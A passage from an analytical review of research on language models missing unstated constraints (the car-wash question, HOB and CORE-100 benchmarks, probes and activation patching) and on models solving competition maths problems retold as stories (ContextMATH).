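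The March version called this an approximately context-independent rule, but its figures suggest that the need for the car shifted the whole curve, though too little to correct the advice at short distances. Averaged over all distances, scores for the car wash were 1.9 to 13.4 lower than those for the coffee shop, which means that the models leaned more towards driving. Qwen3.5-27B showed the largest shift, 13.4, but still favoured walking at 10 metres, with a score of 2.4.

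These results may not carry over to larger models that reason before they answer. Even the small models did not always follow the shortcut. In a similar test about moving a sofa, which is too heavy to carry on foot, their scores favored the correct answer at every distance tested.

### The first benchmark and its hint

To see whether the problem extended beyond car washes, Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB). Most of them combine a tempting shortcut with an unstated constraint. The shortcut is to choose whatever is nearer, faster or cheaper, or whatever sounds right, such as a petrol station for a tyre repair. The constraints fall into five families:

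| Constraint | What the model has to notice |
|---|---|
| Presence | Something has to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash |
| Capability | The proposed means cannot do the job, as when one person would have to carry a sofa |
| Validity | A precondition does not hold, as when the car has a flat tyre |
| Scope | The place does not offer the service |
| Procedure | A step or the timing is wrong, as when the shop has already closed |

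Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times. Under the strict score, a prompt counted as correct only if all ten answers were correct. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 74.6 percent, and the average was 62.6 percent.

Models averaged 59.2 percent strict accuracy when the prompt left the constraint implicit and 74.5 percent when it included a small hint, such as emphasis on the words "my car". Li and colleagues concluded that the models had the relevant knowledge but failed to infer the constraint by themselves.

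The hints may not account for the full 15-point difference. Some added information as well as emphasis. In a question about getting a 500-pound gun safe upstairs, the hinted version added that the user would be moving it "by myself", which nearly states the obstacle. The two groups of prompts may also have differed in other ways, since the same models averaged 69.2 percent on the benchmark's basic questions with a constraint, only about five points below their score with hints.

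More fundamentally, Li and colleagues did not test the hints on questions without a constraint, so part of the gain may come from models choosing the cautious option more often, whether or not it is needed.

The March version already contained signs of such a lean. Many prompts were paired with a version that removed the constraint, such as a trip to pick up a car wash gift card, or a desk lamp in place of the gun safe. Twelve of the 14 models did worse on these easier questions, and the average fell from 69.2 to 50.9 percent. However, the pairs were only loosely matched. Replacing a safe with a lamp changes much more than one constraint, and according to the notes for that question, either answer is acceptable.

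### Scoring questions in pairs

The revised paper uses model answers collected in July 2026. It pairs each item that has the hidden constraint with a closely matched one that doesn't, and scores the two together.

Let pA be how often a model picks the constraint-respecting action when the constraint applies, such as driving to get the car washed. Let pR be how often it picks the same action when the constraint is gone, such as driving 50 metres for a gift card. Selectivity is the difference:

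S = pA − pR

A model that always recommends driving has a pA of 1 and a pR of 1, so its selectivity is 0. A model that always recommends walking also has a selectivity of 0. To reach 1, a model must recommend driving whenever the car is needed and walking whenever it isn't.

There are two ways to fall short. Over-activation (OA) means acting as if an absent constraint applied, so OA equals pR. Under-activation (UA) means missing a constraint that does apply, so UA equals 1 − pA. Averaging a model's accuracy on the two versions gives a balanced score, which Li and colleagues call SBA:

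SBA = (pA + 1 − pR) / 2

Subtracting this from pA shows how much the usual kind of benchmark, with only constraint-active questions, flatters a model:

pA − SBA = (pA − 1 + pR) / 2 = (OA − UA) / 2

pA is a fair summary if a model makes both kinds of error equally often, but it is too high if most of the model's errors are overly cautious.

GPT-5.4 chose the constraint-respecting action 91.6 percent of the time when the constraint applied and 30.6 percent of the time when it didn't. Its selectivity, the difference between those rates, is 0.610. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy in the two cases (0.916 and 0.694), is 0.805, so the usual score of 0.916 overstates its performance by 0.111. That gap is half the difference between its over-activation rate (0.306) and its under-activation rate (0.084).

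### CORE-100

The pairs come from CORE-100, a new set of 100 scenarios. Li and colleagues wrote each scenario in four versions that differ by minimal edits. In the first, the constraint applies but is unstated. The second removes the constraint. The third adds a clause stating it, and the fourth instead adds a neutral clause of similar length, to check whether any extra detail would help. For the car wash, the third version might say that the car has to be there for the wash, and the fourth that the car is a dark blue family hatchback.

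A pool of 22 trained annotators checked that people prefer different actions depending on whether the constraint is present. Only 54 of the first 100 candidates passed, and Li and colleagues filled the remaining places in two more rounds. Each of ten models then answered every version seven times, choosing between two options.

| Who answered | Chose the constraint-respecting action when it was needed (pA) | Chose it when it wasn't (pR) | Selectivity | Change in pA when the prompt stated the constraint, in points |
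|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 0.876 | +0.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 12.1% | 0.843 | +3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 16.7% | 0.826 | +0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18.4% | 0.816 | −1.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7% | 19.2% | 0.795 | +1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 22.6% | 0.714 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.1% | 24.9% | 0.652 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4% | 23.7% | 0.637 | +11.0 |
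| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 0.610 | +5.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 0.410 | +16.3 |
| Human annotators | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.867 | n/a |

All ten models apply absent constraints more often than they miss present ones. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on constraint-active questions, with a perfect score, but fourth on selectivity. GPT-5.4's most common answer changed correctly between the two versions in 63 scenarios. It was the cautious action both times in 29 scenarios and the shortcut both times in 8.

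The human figures somewhat overstate human performance, because they come from the same ratings used to choose which scenarios to keep. Over-activation is also a relatively mild error. Someone who needlessly drives 50 metres for a gift card still gets the card, while someone who walks to the car wash can't get the car washed. Over-activation may therefore be the better mistake for users, but researchers have to subtract it when measuring whether the model recognised the problem.

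### Which help survives the paired test?

Stating the constraint mainly helped the models that had been missing it. Llama 4 Scout gained 16 points and GPT-OSS-120B gained 11, while models already near 100 percent had almost no room to improve. With the constraint stated, all ten models picked the right action at least 95 percent of the time. The neutral clause changed no model's result by more than 2.3 points, so the gains came from the content of the statement rather than the extra words.

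This is good evidence that the misses were recognition failures, but it comes from behaviour alone, so it doesn't show whether the models held the overlooked fact internally. Stating that fact also leaves very little to solve. Once a model reads that a couch is far too heavy to carry, it only has to choose the option that doesn't involve carrying it.

General instructions helped much less. Li and colleagues tested three on each of four models, telling them to think step by step, list the conditions that the goal requires, or break the goal down into steps and resources. They registered these 12 comparisons in advance and corrected for the chance that one would succeed by luck. Selectivity clearly improved in only one comparison, where breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's by 4.1 points.

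Instructing models to list the conditions had looked promising in March, when it raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on HOB from 81.7 to 88.0 percent and Llama 4 Scout's from 70.3 to 79.3. On CORE-100, the same instruction made GPT-5.4 choose the constraint-respecting action 0.4 points more often when it was needed and 4.9 points more often when it wasn't. Its selectivity fell by 4.4 points, although this fall wasn't significant after the correction either. The later result shows that the instruction can make a model more cautious without making it noticeably better at spotting constraints. Some of the March gain may still be real, because the two benchmarks differ in their questions and grading.

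Another instruction had a much larger effect of this kind. Li and colleagues told models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable, and to check whether their answer would still work. DeepSeek R1 then chose the constraint-respecting action 31 points more often on questions where the constraint didn't apply, and no more often on questions where it did. The instruction would have looked harmless on a benchmark that only included questions where the constraint applied.

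Part of the apparent success of hints and prompts on such benchmarks therefore comes from a general tendency to give the cautious answer. It is hard to say how large that part is for the HOB hints, because they have no constraint-absent counterpart. Li and colleagues also tried only one wording of each instruction, so another wording might work better.

### A grading error that looks like caution

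Apparent over-activation can also come from grading errors. Researchers often use a second model to judge free-form answers and may give it notes on what the question is meant to test. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regrade 120 CORE-100 answers to questions without a constraint, using notes that described the constraint from the other version of the scenario. The judge marked 95 of the 96 correct answers wrong, so a true accuracy of 80 percent would have appeared as less than 1 percent.

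The judge was in effect grading answers to a different question. When Li and colleagues removed the misleading notes, it graded all 120 answers correctly. The same notes caused no errors on the other three versions of the scenarios, where the constraint did apply, so validating the judge only on those versions would have missed the problem.

This error does not explain the over-activation in CORE-100, because a simple program that reads off the chosen option produced the main results. It also does not carry over directly to HOB, whose judge was told when a question lacked the constraint. But human annotators agreed with the HOB judge least often on those questions, where one matched it 87 percent of the time and the other 75 percent. The fall from 69.2 to 50.9 percent in the March version is therefore less certain than the CORE-100 figures.

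### The constraint that models still miss

The car wash question belongs to the one family of constraints that models still often miss, in which something has to be present at the destination. In CORE-100, the ten models together chose the right action 73 percent of the time for this family, compared with 92 percent for capability constraints and over 99 percent for the other three families.

Models are worse at recognizing when an object has to come along than at recognizing other kinds of constraint. Selectivity was 0.54 for presence scenarios and at least 0.72 for every other family. A weaker lean towards caution does not explain this gap. When the constraint was absent, models chose the cautious action 19 percent of the time in presence scenarios and 21 to 28 percent in the others, a difference well within chance.

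Accuracy varied widely between models. When the constraint applied, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on the presence scenarios, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were right 96 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 69 percent of the time, GPT-5.4 47 percent and Llama 4 Scout 28 percent. GPT-5.4 made no mistakes on the other four families.

Only 16 scenarios involve presence, and Li and colleagues call the breakdown exploratory, so the percentages could easily change with a larger set. But presence was also the hardest family in HOB, where the models averaged 44 percent under the strict criterion.

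## Does the model hold the overlooked fact internally?

A model that advises walking to the car wash may never have worked out that the car has to be there, or it may have worked this out but given it too little weight. Both errors produce the same answer, and stating the constraint in the prompt would probably correct either one, so a hint experiment can't distinguish them.

The model's written reasoning is only weak evidence of whether it holds the fact. Jo scored the car wash replies to the long interview-coaching prompt on their advice and on whether they mentioned that the car has to be at the car wash. With one user profile, 7 of 20 replies mentioned this and 6 passed by advising the user to drive, but only 2 did both.

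In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman, who also worked on *The Model Says Walk*, look for the overlooked fact inside two models. They conclude that overlooking a hidden constraint is "a routing problem, not a knowledge problem", meaning the fact is present in the model but doesn't reach the part of the computation that chooses the answer.

### Probes and patches

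A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which the next layer takes as input. Researchers can record hidden states in an open-weight model because they can run it on their own computers, but outsiders cannot record them in models such as GPT-5.4.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the hidden states from one layer. It gives each number a weight and adds up the results:

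score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here the h values are the hidden state, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A score above zero means "constraint present" and one below zero means "constraint absent". Researchers train the probe on some scenarios and test it on others. If the probe does well on the new scenarios, the hidden states contain something that differs between prompts with the constraint and prompts without it.

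Activation patching tests whether a hidden state affects the answer. Researchers run the model on a donor prompt, such as one stating that the car has to be at the car wash, and save the hidden state at one layer. They then run the model on a prompt without that statement, replace the hidden state at the same layer with the saved one, and let the remaining layers run. If the model now favours driving, something in the copied state caused the change.

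Li, Krishnan and Padman measure this change in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Their score is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the shortcut answer. Each additional nat multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 2.7.

### The four conditions

They set four conditions and tested them on Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, both fairly small models:

| Condition | What it measures | Threshold | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
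|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | How often a probe can tell whether the constraint applies | At least 80% | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Symmetry | The gap in the probe's accuracy between prompts with and without the constraint | At most 5 points | 1.1 points | 2.4 points |
| Routing | The correlation between the strength of the probe's signal and the model's preference for the right answer | At least 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.224 |
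| Repair | The change in that preference after patching | Above noise of about 3 nats | +6.38 nats | −0.07 nats |

Both models pass the knowledge and symmetry tests but fall short on routing. Only Qwen3-14B passes the repair test. Patching raised its average score from 1.40, or odds of about four to one in favour of the right answer, to 7.78, or about 2,400 to one. On prompts where the constraint didn't apply, patching changed its score by only −0.84. Patching did nothing for GPT-OSS-20B, which Li, Krishnan and Padman call a textbook routing failure.

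The routing result is less clear than the verdict suggests. The table gives correlations at the layer where each probe was most accurate. The paper also reports that the highest correlation at any layer was below 0.30, but for GPT-OSS-20B it was 0.302. With 100 scenarios, a correlation of 0.224 is also hard to distinguish from 0.30.

A weak correlation between the internal signal and the answer doesn't prove that the model ignores the constraint, either. If the signal were equally strong for every prompt with the constraint, its strength could not predict differences in the answer, even if the model relied on the signal completely.

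The paper also includes a hint ladder for six models accessible only through their developers' services. Accuracy rose with every step, while the average for three matched controls stayed flat. So the content of the hints mattered, but the result shows only that the models could use the fact once they had it.

### Could the probe be reading the wording?

The two versions of each scenario differ by an edited fact, so a probe may detect the edit rather than the constraint. Testing on new scenarios rules out a probe that has only memorised that "gift card" means no constraint. The probe could still rely on wording that the constraint-absent prompts share, such as mentions of lighter objects or shorter sentences. The symmetry condition doesn't rule this out, because a probe that relies on wording could be equally accurate on both versions.

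How serious this is depends on how closely the versions match. When Li and colleagues audited 100 pairs from their first benchmark, HOB, only four met their criteria for a minimal edit, and the two versions in a pair differed by an average of ten words in length. All of the later CORE-100 pairs met those criteria, and none differed by more than two words. Li, Krishnan and Padman call their scenarios CORE100, but they collected their data in May 2026, before the first CORE-100 scenarios were finalized in July. They must have used a different or earlier set, which may have been less closely matched.

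One way to check whether a probe detects more than the wording of a request is to train a classifier on the text alone. *Structured but Silent* (2026) made this comparison for probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for. On ordinary requests, probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 94 percent of the time and text-only classifiers 83 to 86 percent. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes fell to 60 percent and the text-only classifiers to between 36 and 39 percent. The hidden states did contain information beyond the wording, but on ordinary requests the text alone was enough to get most of the probes' accuracy. An accuracy of 88 or 94.5 percent on hidden constraints means little without a similar comparison, and none of the four conditions includes one.

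A stricter check keeps the words the same and changes only their arrangement. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked the very small model Qwen3-0.6B whether conclusions followed from given premises. It answered yes for all 1,200 conclusions, although half were invalid. A probe scored a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The figure was still 90 percent for 73 invalid conclusions that used almost exactly the same words as the valid ones.

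Even so, wording accounted for much of the overall result. A probe still reached 82 percent after Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, which left nothing for the conclusion to follow from.

A similar test for the car wash could use the sentences "My car is dirty and my bike is clean" and "My bike is dirty and my car is clean", each followed by a question about taking the dirty one to a washing bay 50 metres away. Both versions use the same words in a different order, but only the first requires driving.

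Comparing layers also helps show whether the model worked out the constraint or the probe was only detecting wording. In the logic test, the signal stayed near chance through layer 4 and then grew, as one would expect if the model were working something out. For hidden constraints, the GPT-OSS-20B probe was already 87.5 percent accurate at layer 4 of 24, nearly its best result at any layer, which suggests it was detecting wording. The Qwen3-14B probe rose from 81.5 percent at layer 4 to 94.5 percent at layer 27, which is stronger evidence that the model computed the constraint.

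### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A model's hidden states can contain information that doesn't affect its answer. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested this on 400 patient messages, 144 of which described something dangerous. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 45 percent of the dangerous messages, but a probe of its hidden states ranked a dangerous message above a harmless one 98 percent of the time. Adjusting the hidden states to resemble those of detected hazards corrected at most 19 of the 79 misses and made the model miss 4 of the 65 hazards it had detected.

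The gap between the probe and the answers is smaller than it looks. The program that read the answers missed advice phrased in the third person, and a better version raised the model's measured detection rate from 45 to 73 percent. The model therefore probably detected some of the 79 dangers it was counted as missing. The source of the messages also gave an easy clue to which were dangerous. A physician had written 132 of the 144 dangerous messages for research, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patients. A probe could score about 83 percent on the same measure by telling the two sources apart, without any medical knowledge.

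Patching is better evidence than probing that a model uses information, but the donor prompt here states the constraint. The Qwen3-14B result shows that a hidden state formed after reading the constraint can lead to the right answer, much as an ordinary hint does, not that the model had worked out the constraint without being told. A more direct test would be to copy the state from a prompt where the constraint applies but isn't stated into one where it doesn't apply, and check whether the answer becomes more cautious.

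The patch also replaced the whole hidden state at the last token, not just the part that the probe reads. By layer 27, that state may already contain a preference for one of the options. If so, patching would transfer the answer along with the constraint.

The failure to repair GPT-OSS-20B is ambiguous too. Li, Krishnan and Padman patched one layer at a time and acknowledge that patching several at once might work. The noise was also about 3 nats, so they could have missed an effect of 2 nats, which would multiply the odds by about seven.

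Output probabilities suggest that the constraint influences both models. In the revised version of their distance experiment, Li and colleagues found that changing the errand from getting coffee to washing the car moved Qwen3-14B towards driving by an average of 7.1 nats and GPT-OSS-20B by 2.0. Both still favoured walking at 100 metres. Part of the shift may come from an association between the word "car" and driving, but the figures are at least as consistent with the constraint having too little influence on the answer as with it having none.

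Villuri and colleagues found a case of this kind in the model that always answered "yes". Its preference for "yes" over "no" was stronger for a valid conclusion than for an invalid one 89 percent of the time. But the preference was positive for every conclusion, so the answer never changed. Subtracting a constant from this preference, with the constant estimated on other logical structures, raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the model's output preference almost disappeared, at 98.9 versus 98.0 percent.

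Apparent hidden knowledge can therefore be a strong bias towards one answer, which researchers can detect without examining the model's internals. The bias towards caution in the car wash experiments may partly be a fault of this kind. Researchers could easily try subtracting a constant on hidden-constraint questions before concluding that the model holds the fact but can't use it.

Hidden states in both models differ depending on whether the constraint applies, and in one of them a hidden state formed when the constraint is stated can correct the answer. This evidence does not yet show whether either model infers the constraint unaided, so it supports a weaker claim than "a routing problem, not a knowledge problem". Two small models are also a poor basis for a claim about models in general.

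### Do prompts make models overcautious?

Li, Krishnan and Padman also report that prompts meant to help do great harm when no constraint applies. Li and colleagues found almost no such effect on CORE-100, using similar instructions and four of the same models:

| Model | "Step by step": points lost, Li, Krishnan and Padman | "Step by step": points lost, CORE-100 | "List the conditions": points lost, Li, Krishnan and Padman | "List the conditions": points lost, CORE-100 |
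|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.4 | 1.3 | 35.1 | −2.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.9 | 1.3 | 53.4 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.8 | 0.3 | 44.7 | 4.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.7 | −0.5 | 54.4 | −1.3 |

The figures are percentage points of accuracy lost on questions without the constraint, so a negative number is a gain.

Grading is an obvious possible explanation, since misleading notes can make a judge reject nearly every correct answer of this type. Li, Krishnan and Padman used Qwen3-32B as a judge, while a program read off the chosen option for the CORE-100 results. However, Li and colleagues describe the judge's instructions as a prompt for extracting multiple-choice answers, which need not include any notes on the constraint. A judge that was always misled would also have given low scores when the models received no extra instruction, but GPT-OSS-120B scored 87 percent on those questions.

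The choice of judge doesn't explain the difference by itself. Qwen3-32B also graded HOB, where its notes correctly said that the constraint had been removed. On HOB, telling models to list the conditions increased the share of constraint-absent questions they got right on all ten attempts. GPT-5.4's share rose from 59 to 71 percent, and Llama 4 Scout's from 28 to 58 percent. In the study by Li, Krishnan and Padman, the same kind of instruction lowered GPT-5.4's score by 45 points and Llama 4 Scout's by 34.

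The paper's own explanation is that the instructions make models mention the constraint far more often, and that models then act on it whether or not it applies. But the paper counted a reply as mentioning the constraint if the reply shared two content words with a description of the constraint. A reply about collecting a gift card from the car wash could easily be counted because it contains "car" and "wash".

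Their test of reasoning budgets raises further doubts. They gave four models nominal budgets from 256 to about 16,000 tokens and found that more reasoning made little difference. Accuracy on questions without the constraint was very low at every budget. DeepSeek R1 scored 17 to 20 percent on those questions, compared with 76 percent in the main experiment. But DeepSeek's service ignores the budget setting, so the budget can't have caused the drop. The results also include an impossible accuracy of −0.02 for Claude Opus 4.6. Either something else changed between the two experiments, or some of the figures are wrong.

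None of these factors clearly explains the disagreement by itself. The near-zero effects that Li and colleagues found are easier to trust because they come from closely matched questions and don't depend on a judge.

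## Where do models go wrong when a mathematical problem is told as a story?

Once a model notices that the car has to be at the car wash, it has almost nothing left to solve. With a mathematical story, a model can fail to formulate the problem correctly, or formulate it correctly and still fail to solve it.

Cao and colleagues examined both kinds of failure in January 2026 with ContextMATH, a benchmark that retells competition problems as stories. Models did clearly worse on the stories, and the researchers attribute most of the extra errors to formulating the problem incorrectly. Stories seem to cause such errors, but parts of the study's design probably exaggerate their share.

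### One problem in three forms

ContextMATH starts with problems in mathematical form. It takes 30 from each year of the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests and the rest from the harder part of MATH-500, a set of competition problems easier than AIME's. OpenAI's o1-mini rewrote them as stories, and three reviewers with experience in competitive mathematics checked the results.

There are two kinds of story. In scenario grounding (SG), the story includes every number and condition. In complexity scaling (CS), which covers only the AIME problems, the solver must work out some conditions from clues. All the stories are meant to have an answer, unlike the questions that test whether a model notices missing information.

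One AIME problem from 2025 asks how many ordered triples of numbers meet two conditions, and wants only the last three digits of the count. These are the conditions in each version:

| Version | Which numbers are allowed | What their cubes must do |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Positive integers a, b and c, each at most 3⁶ | a³ + b³ + c³ is a multiple of 3⁷ |
| SG | Positive values for three parts of an energy system, none above 729 | The sum of their third powers is divisible by 2,187 |
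| CS | Whole numbers of steps for three drones, below a threshold that is a power of 3. A drone may take 250 steps but not 2,000. | The sum of the cubes is a multiple of a certain power of 3. A sum of 1,458 fails and 8,748 works. |

The SG version gives the solver the same numbers in different words, but in the CS version the solver first has to work them out. The threshold must be 729, because it is the only power of 3 that allows 250 steps but not 2,000. The second number must be 3⁷, because 1,458 is 2 × 3⁶ and 8,748 is 4 × 3⁷. The solver then has to count the right triples among about 387 million, as in the original problem.

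Even a carefully checked story can change the problem slightly. The original problem allows the number 729, but the drone story requires the drones to stay below it. This changes the answer from 735 to 422, so a model that followed the story exactly as written would get no credit.

### How much harder are the stories?

The researchers tested 46 open-weight models and 15 proprietary ones. These are the results of six of them on the 2025 AIME problems:

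| Model | Original | SG | CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.0% | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.7% | 73.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.3% | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| o3 | 76.7% | 70.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.0% | 54.4% | 45.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 19.6% | 9.6% | 5.8% |

These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The open-weight models had 16 attempts at each problem, but the proprietary models had only one, so GPT-5's fall from 90 to 80 percent amounts to three problems. The drop in scores does not seem to come from a few badly written stories, since two further sets of SG stories for the 2024 problems gave similar results.

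On average, proprietary models lost 13 points on SG and 20 on CS. For open-weight models, the paper reports losses of 13 and 34 points, but the second figure is misleading. It appears to come from comparing CS scores, which exist only for AIME, with an average that also includes the easier MATH-500 problems. On AIME alone, the open-weight models lost about 22 points on CS, close to the proprietary models' 20.

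The original problem supplies the whole formulation, so dividing a model's score on the stories by its score on the originals gives a rough estimate of how often it formulates the stories correctly. For GPT-5 on SG stories, this is 0.80 / 0.90, or 0.89. Its chance of solving a problem once formulated is 0.90, so formulation and solving are about equally large obstacles. On CS stories, the estimate falls to 0.74, and formulation becomes the larger obstacle. For the small R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, solving is the larger obstacle on both kinds of story.

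These estimates assume that the story changes only the formulation. CS is designed to add solving work, which breaks that assumption. One story replaces "25 indicator lights" with the fact that the lights form exactly 300 different pairs. A model might fully understand this and still solve n(n − 1)/2 = 300 incorrectly. The instructions for writing CS stories also included adding irrelevant details, so a failure could also come from distraction.

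Familiarity may explain part of the drop even on SG. AIME problems appear online with their solutions, so a model could have learned some of the originals but none of the new stories. Further mathematical training raised one 7-billion-parameter model from 41.7 to 54.2 percent on the 2025 originals but only from 22.5 to 26.7 percent on their SG versions. The model could have memorised problems, or its skill could work mainly on textbook wording. Testing it on originals reworded without a story would help distinguish these explanations.

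### Are most of the errors formulation errors?

Cao and colleagues asked GPT-5 to classify the errors that DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B made on the AIME stories. GPT-5 labelled about 80 percent of these errors as formulation errors.

However, the classification covered only stories whose original version the model had solved. This is a reasonable way to find out what the story added, but it leaves out most of the problems that the model can't solve in any form. Qwen3-32B failed 45.6 percent of the 2025 SG stories and 30 percent of the originals. If it also fails every story whose original it can't solve, the classification could cover only the remaining 15.6 percentage points. Formulation errors would then make up about a quarter of its failures on these stories.

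The label can also be doubtful. In the paper's main example of a formulation error, two rectangular platforms stand beside a straight track. One is 107 metres long and 16 wide, the other 184 metres long and 17 wide. The story specifies which corners touch the track but not whether "long" means from front to back or from side to side. For the first platform it has to mean front to back. DeepSeek R1 reasonably assumed the same for the second, but the intended answer requires the 184 metres to run from side to side. GPT-5 attributed the error to the model misreading the story, though the cause was arguably the story's ambiguous wording.

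### What do necessity and sufficiency measure?

The researchers also measured formulation directly. They asked each model to strip away the story and write only the mathematical problem, and o1-mini judged whether the result was equivalent to the original. From this they calculated three figures, where F means that the formulation was correct and R that the model got the right answer:

| Measure | What it asks | GPT-5 |
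|---|---|---|
| Formulation accuracy, P(F) | How often does the model formulate the story correctly? | 81.4% |
| Formulation necessity, P(F given R) | Of the stories it solves, how many does it formulate correctly? | 85.6% |
| Formulation sufficiency, P(R given F) | Of the stories it formulates correctly, how many does it solve? | 82.7% |

On the 30 CS stories from 2024, for example, GPT-5's percentages correspond to 24 solved stories, 23 correct formulations and 19 stories with both. Necessity, the share of solved stories that were also formulated correctly, is therefore 19/24, or 79.2 percent. Sufficiency, the share of correctly formulated stories that were also solved, is 19/23, or 82.6 percent.

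The model wrote its formulation in one attempt and its solution in another, so it could misread the story the first time and read it correctly the second. Both figures therefore describe how often a correct formulation and a correct answer occur on the same problem. Neither shows that one caused the other, although their names suggest that a correct formulation is needed for a correct answer and nearly guarantees one.

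The counts behind GPT-5's figures on all 120 AIME stories make this clearer:

| | Solved the story | Did not solve it |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation judged correct | 78 | 17 |
| Formulation judged wrong | 15 | 10 |

GPT-5 solved 82 percent of the stories it formulated correctly, but also 60 percent (15 stories) of those it apparently formulated wrongly. If a correct formulation is necessary, it must have used one while solving those 15. Some of the 15 may be judging errors. o1-mini's judgments of two other models matched those of human judges in just over 90 percent of cases, and a 10 percent error rate could account for about nine of the 15.

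A high necessity figure also means little without a baseline. If formulation and solving were independent, necessity would equal formulation accuracy. GPT-5's necessity is 85.6 percent, only about four points above its formulation accuracy of 81.4 percent. The gap is wider for smaller models such as Qwen3-4B, which has a necessity of 79.2 percent and a formulation accuracy of 61.6 percent. Difficulty could explain part of even this wider gap, because a problem that is hard to formulate also tends to be hard to solve.

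The direct measurements roughly agree with the estimates from dividing scores. Qwen3-32B formulated 72.5 percent of the 2025 SG stories correctly, compared with an estimate of 78 percent, and 59.2 percent of the CS stories, compared with an estimate of 64 percent. GPT-5's direct figures are also somewhat lower than its estimates. This agreement is better evidence of a real formulation problem than the necessity figure is, because the two methods have different weaknesses.

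### Can one model formulate and another solve?

If formulation were a self-contained skill, a specialist model could turn each story into a mathematical problem and pass it to a solver. Cao and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, using each model in both roles. The table gives the average accuracy on the stories.

| Who formulates the story | Qwen3-8B solves | Qwen3-14B solves |
|---|---|---|
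| The solver itself, with no separate step | 53.9% | 57.7% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 48.9% | 51.8% |
| Untrained Qwen3-14B | 53.4% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-8B trained to formulate | 20.8% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-14B trained to formulate | 22.3% | 24.6% |

Training the specialist made the results far worse. The researchers conclude that formulation is hard to learn from pairs of stories and problems alone and can't be reduced to isolated parts.

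The results for the untrained models give less reason for pessimism about separating the stages. When Qwen3-14B formulated the stories for Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell by only half a point, even though the solver depended on a single formulation. So the stages can be separated with little loss of accuracy if the formulation is good enough, although separating them didn't improve accuracy here either.

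The training method may be to blame for the collapse. Each training example went straight from a story to the finished problem, which could have taught a reasoning model to skip its working. Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025), in *AbstRaL*, found something similar on easier problems. They trained models to solve school problems with symbols in place of numbers, and then had an equation solver calculate the answer. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems with changed names and numbers:

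| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting with worked examples | 87.7% |
| Full training, including reinforcement learning | 90.2% |
| Training on examples only | 78.5% |
| Full training, but writing the equations without any working | 69.3% |

A trained formulation stage can therefore help, at least on school problems, but training it on examples alone, or without the working, is worse than not training it. The benefit for this model was small, and on the unchanged problems it scored lower after full training (91 percent) than with ordinary prompting (95 percent). A much smaller model gained more, rising from 34.0 to 44.6 percent on the changed problems.

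Using one model for both stages can also work. In *CoMAT*, Leang, Gema and Cohen (2025) had models convert a question into symbols and then reason from them. Across four models, this outperformed ordinary step-by-step reasoning on six of seven benchmarks, with gains of about 4.5 percent on two of them.

A model that formulates a problem wrongly at the start may never correct the mistake in later steps. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) compares ordinary written reasoning with methods in which the model writes a program. After a change to one problem, two of the programming methods failed on 9 of 11 variants, while written reasoning failed on 2. In another problem, about the hours someone spends writing to pen pals, a method that builds its program in steps answered 6 instead of 3 all eight times. Running more code did not help, because each step followed from the same misreading.

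### Does practice with stories help?

Training models to solve stories from start to finish worked better than training a specialist. Cao and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3 on 50,000 ordinary problems, on story versions of the same problems, or on both, for the same number of steps. The results for Qwen3-14B-Base on the 2024 AIME problems were:

| Training data | Original | SG | CS |
|---|---|---|---|
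| None | 14.8% | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| Ordinary problems | 50.4% | 39.0% | 25.2% |
| Stories | 58.3% | 46.4% | 38.8% |
| Both | 56.5% | 52.5% | 38.8% |

Compared with ordinary problems, stories raised the SG score by 7 points and the score on the originals by 8, so the gap between the two stayed at about 12 points. Only the mixture narrowed the gap, to 4 points, but on the 2025 problems it was still almost 13 points.

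Much of the gain from stories therefore looks like a general improvement in solving. This may be because DeepSeek R1 wrote the example solutions for the ordinary problems, while Qwen3-32B apparently wrote those for the stories. A fairer test would use the same model for both.

### Why do simpler problems show the opposite?

Cheng and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their models were better at writing the right expression for a school problem than at calculating the expression's value. Three differences between the studies explain most of the disagreement.

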